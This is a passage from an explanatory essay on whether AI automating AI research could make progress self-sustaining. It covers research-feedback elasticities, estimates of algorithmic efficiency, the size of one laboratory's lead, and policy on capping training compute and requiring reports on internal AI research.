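The bottleneck is therefore most severe for large, scale-dependent ideas. Agents could run huge numbers of tests on small improvements that work equally well at every scale, because those tests can use tiny models. Josephson and colleagues concluded from their review of past advances that the need for large tests makes an explosion harder to achieve. Chan and colleagues are less certain, because researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and AI systems might learn to do it better.

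### Whether AI progress is already feeding on itself

AI systems already do much of the work at AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026. By August, AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. These figures measure how much work AI does, but not how much faster models improve as a result. An agent could run a quarter of a company's experiments without finding anything that people would have missed.

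Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the effect on progress. They ask whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. One improvement has to pass through three links to produce the next:

- More capable AI increases effective research effort.
- More research effort improves algorithmic efficiency.
- Better efficiency produces more capable AI.

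Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in its output for a 1% change in its input. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if that product is above 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. A 1% rise in effective compute adds about 0.065 points. They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each one-point rise increases research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest an increase of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The strength of the loop would then be 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

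This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate, including two from Gundlach and colleagues for small and frontier-scale training. The table varies only this rate and keeps their other assumptions. The needed increases in the table are in log terms, so the current estimate of 9% corresponds to 0.09.

| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Increase needed per ECI point | Current strength of the loop |
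|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small scale) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold (frontier scale) | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold (Ho's later guess) | 2.10 | 0.07 | 1.2 |

If progress were tenfold a year, AI would already be sustaining its own acceleration, but at 1.5-fold the feedback loop would have to become almost five times stronger for that to happen. The slower rate may better indicate how fast progress would be with fixed compute, because it leaves out most of the gains that came from scaling up. The dispute over large and small innovations therefore affects whether progress sustains its own acceleration more than the difference between 9% and 15% does.

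The 9% figure is also uncertain. It relies on reports of engineers' productivity, which range from 1.4–2 times in a METR survey to about 4 times at Anthropic. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these effects hard to interpret, but they see a clear upward trend and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues also judge that AI research is approaching the threshold, but they cite the same calculation, so their judgment is not independent support.

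In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists called the calculation very loose and a first draft. They had considered shortages of data and compute, and the possibility that AI systems improve at research without improving much at other work. None seemed to them strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Predictability, one laboratory's lead and limits on compute

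Progress is easier to predict when it comes from many small improvements. If a field makes an average of 100 equal and independent improvements a year, the number in most years will be within about 10% of the average. If it makes one large discovery every two years on average, about 61% of years will have none, and a few will have two or more.

Growing compute budgets have so far hidden some of this irregularity, because the Transformer's advantage increased gradually with them. A laboratory that discovered a similar idea today could immediately use it at 10^26 FLOP and get most of the gain in a single generation of models. Forecasters who extrapolated the smooth past trend would not anticipate this jump.

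Faster progress of either kind would widen the gap between the leading laboratory and its rivals. Suppose a rival is always six months behind. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the leader's methods are 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. If progress is 2.08 times as fast, as in the example with a 12% share, they are 3.1 times as efficient, and with a 50% share, about 20 times. Ord warns that such gaps make it more likely that one developer will take everything. Ho and Whitfill raise the related concern that economic and military power might become concentrated in a few companies or countries.

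How long a lead lasts may depend on the kind of innovation behind it. A rival who learns of one large idea can copy it from a short description, while copying a thousand small improvements to data and code takes much more information. But a large idea could put a laboratory far ahead while it stays secret. If the idea is scale-dependent, other laboratories with large compute budgets will also find it easier to discover, which may shorten the lead.

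Limits on training compute would work better if most progress depends on scale. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Under the proposal's assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run at the cap would, after five years, match what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute needed fell only 1.5-fold a year, the run would match what takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP today. The cap would then stay effective for much longer, and governments would have less reason to restrict research as well.

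The opposite policy, letting compute grow while trying to slow the discovery of new algorithms, would be harder to maintain. Forethought cites a plan in which training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Over that range, an idea that scaled as well as the Transformer did against the LSTM would become about 95 times more valuable. It would be hard to overlook, like the badly built Transformer in Forethought's imagined 2026.

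But if AI systems can find enough small improvements that need no extra compute, a limit on hardware will become less effective every month. Eth and Davidson therefore recommend continuously monitoring companies' research and the most powerful systems they use internally. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on how quickly algorithms improve, what fraction of research contributions AI produces, and how spending is divided among people, experiments and AI labour. With these figures, regulators could estimate r directly instead of inferring it from a period when compute and the number of researchers were growing together.
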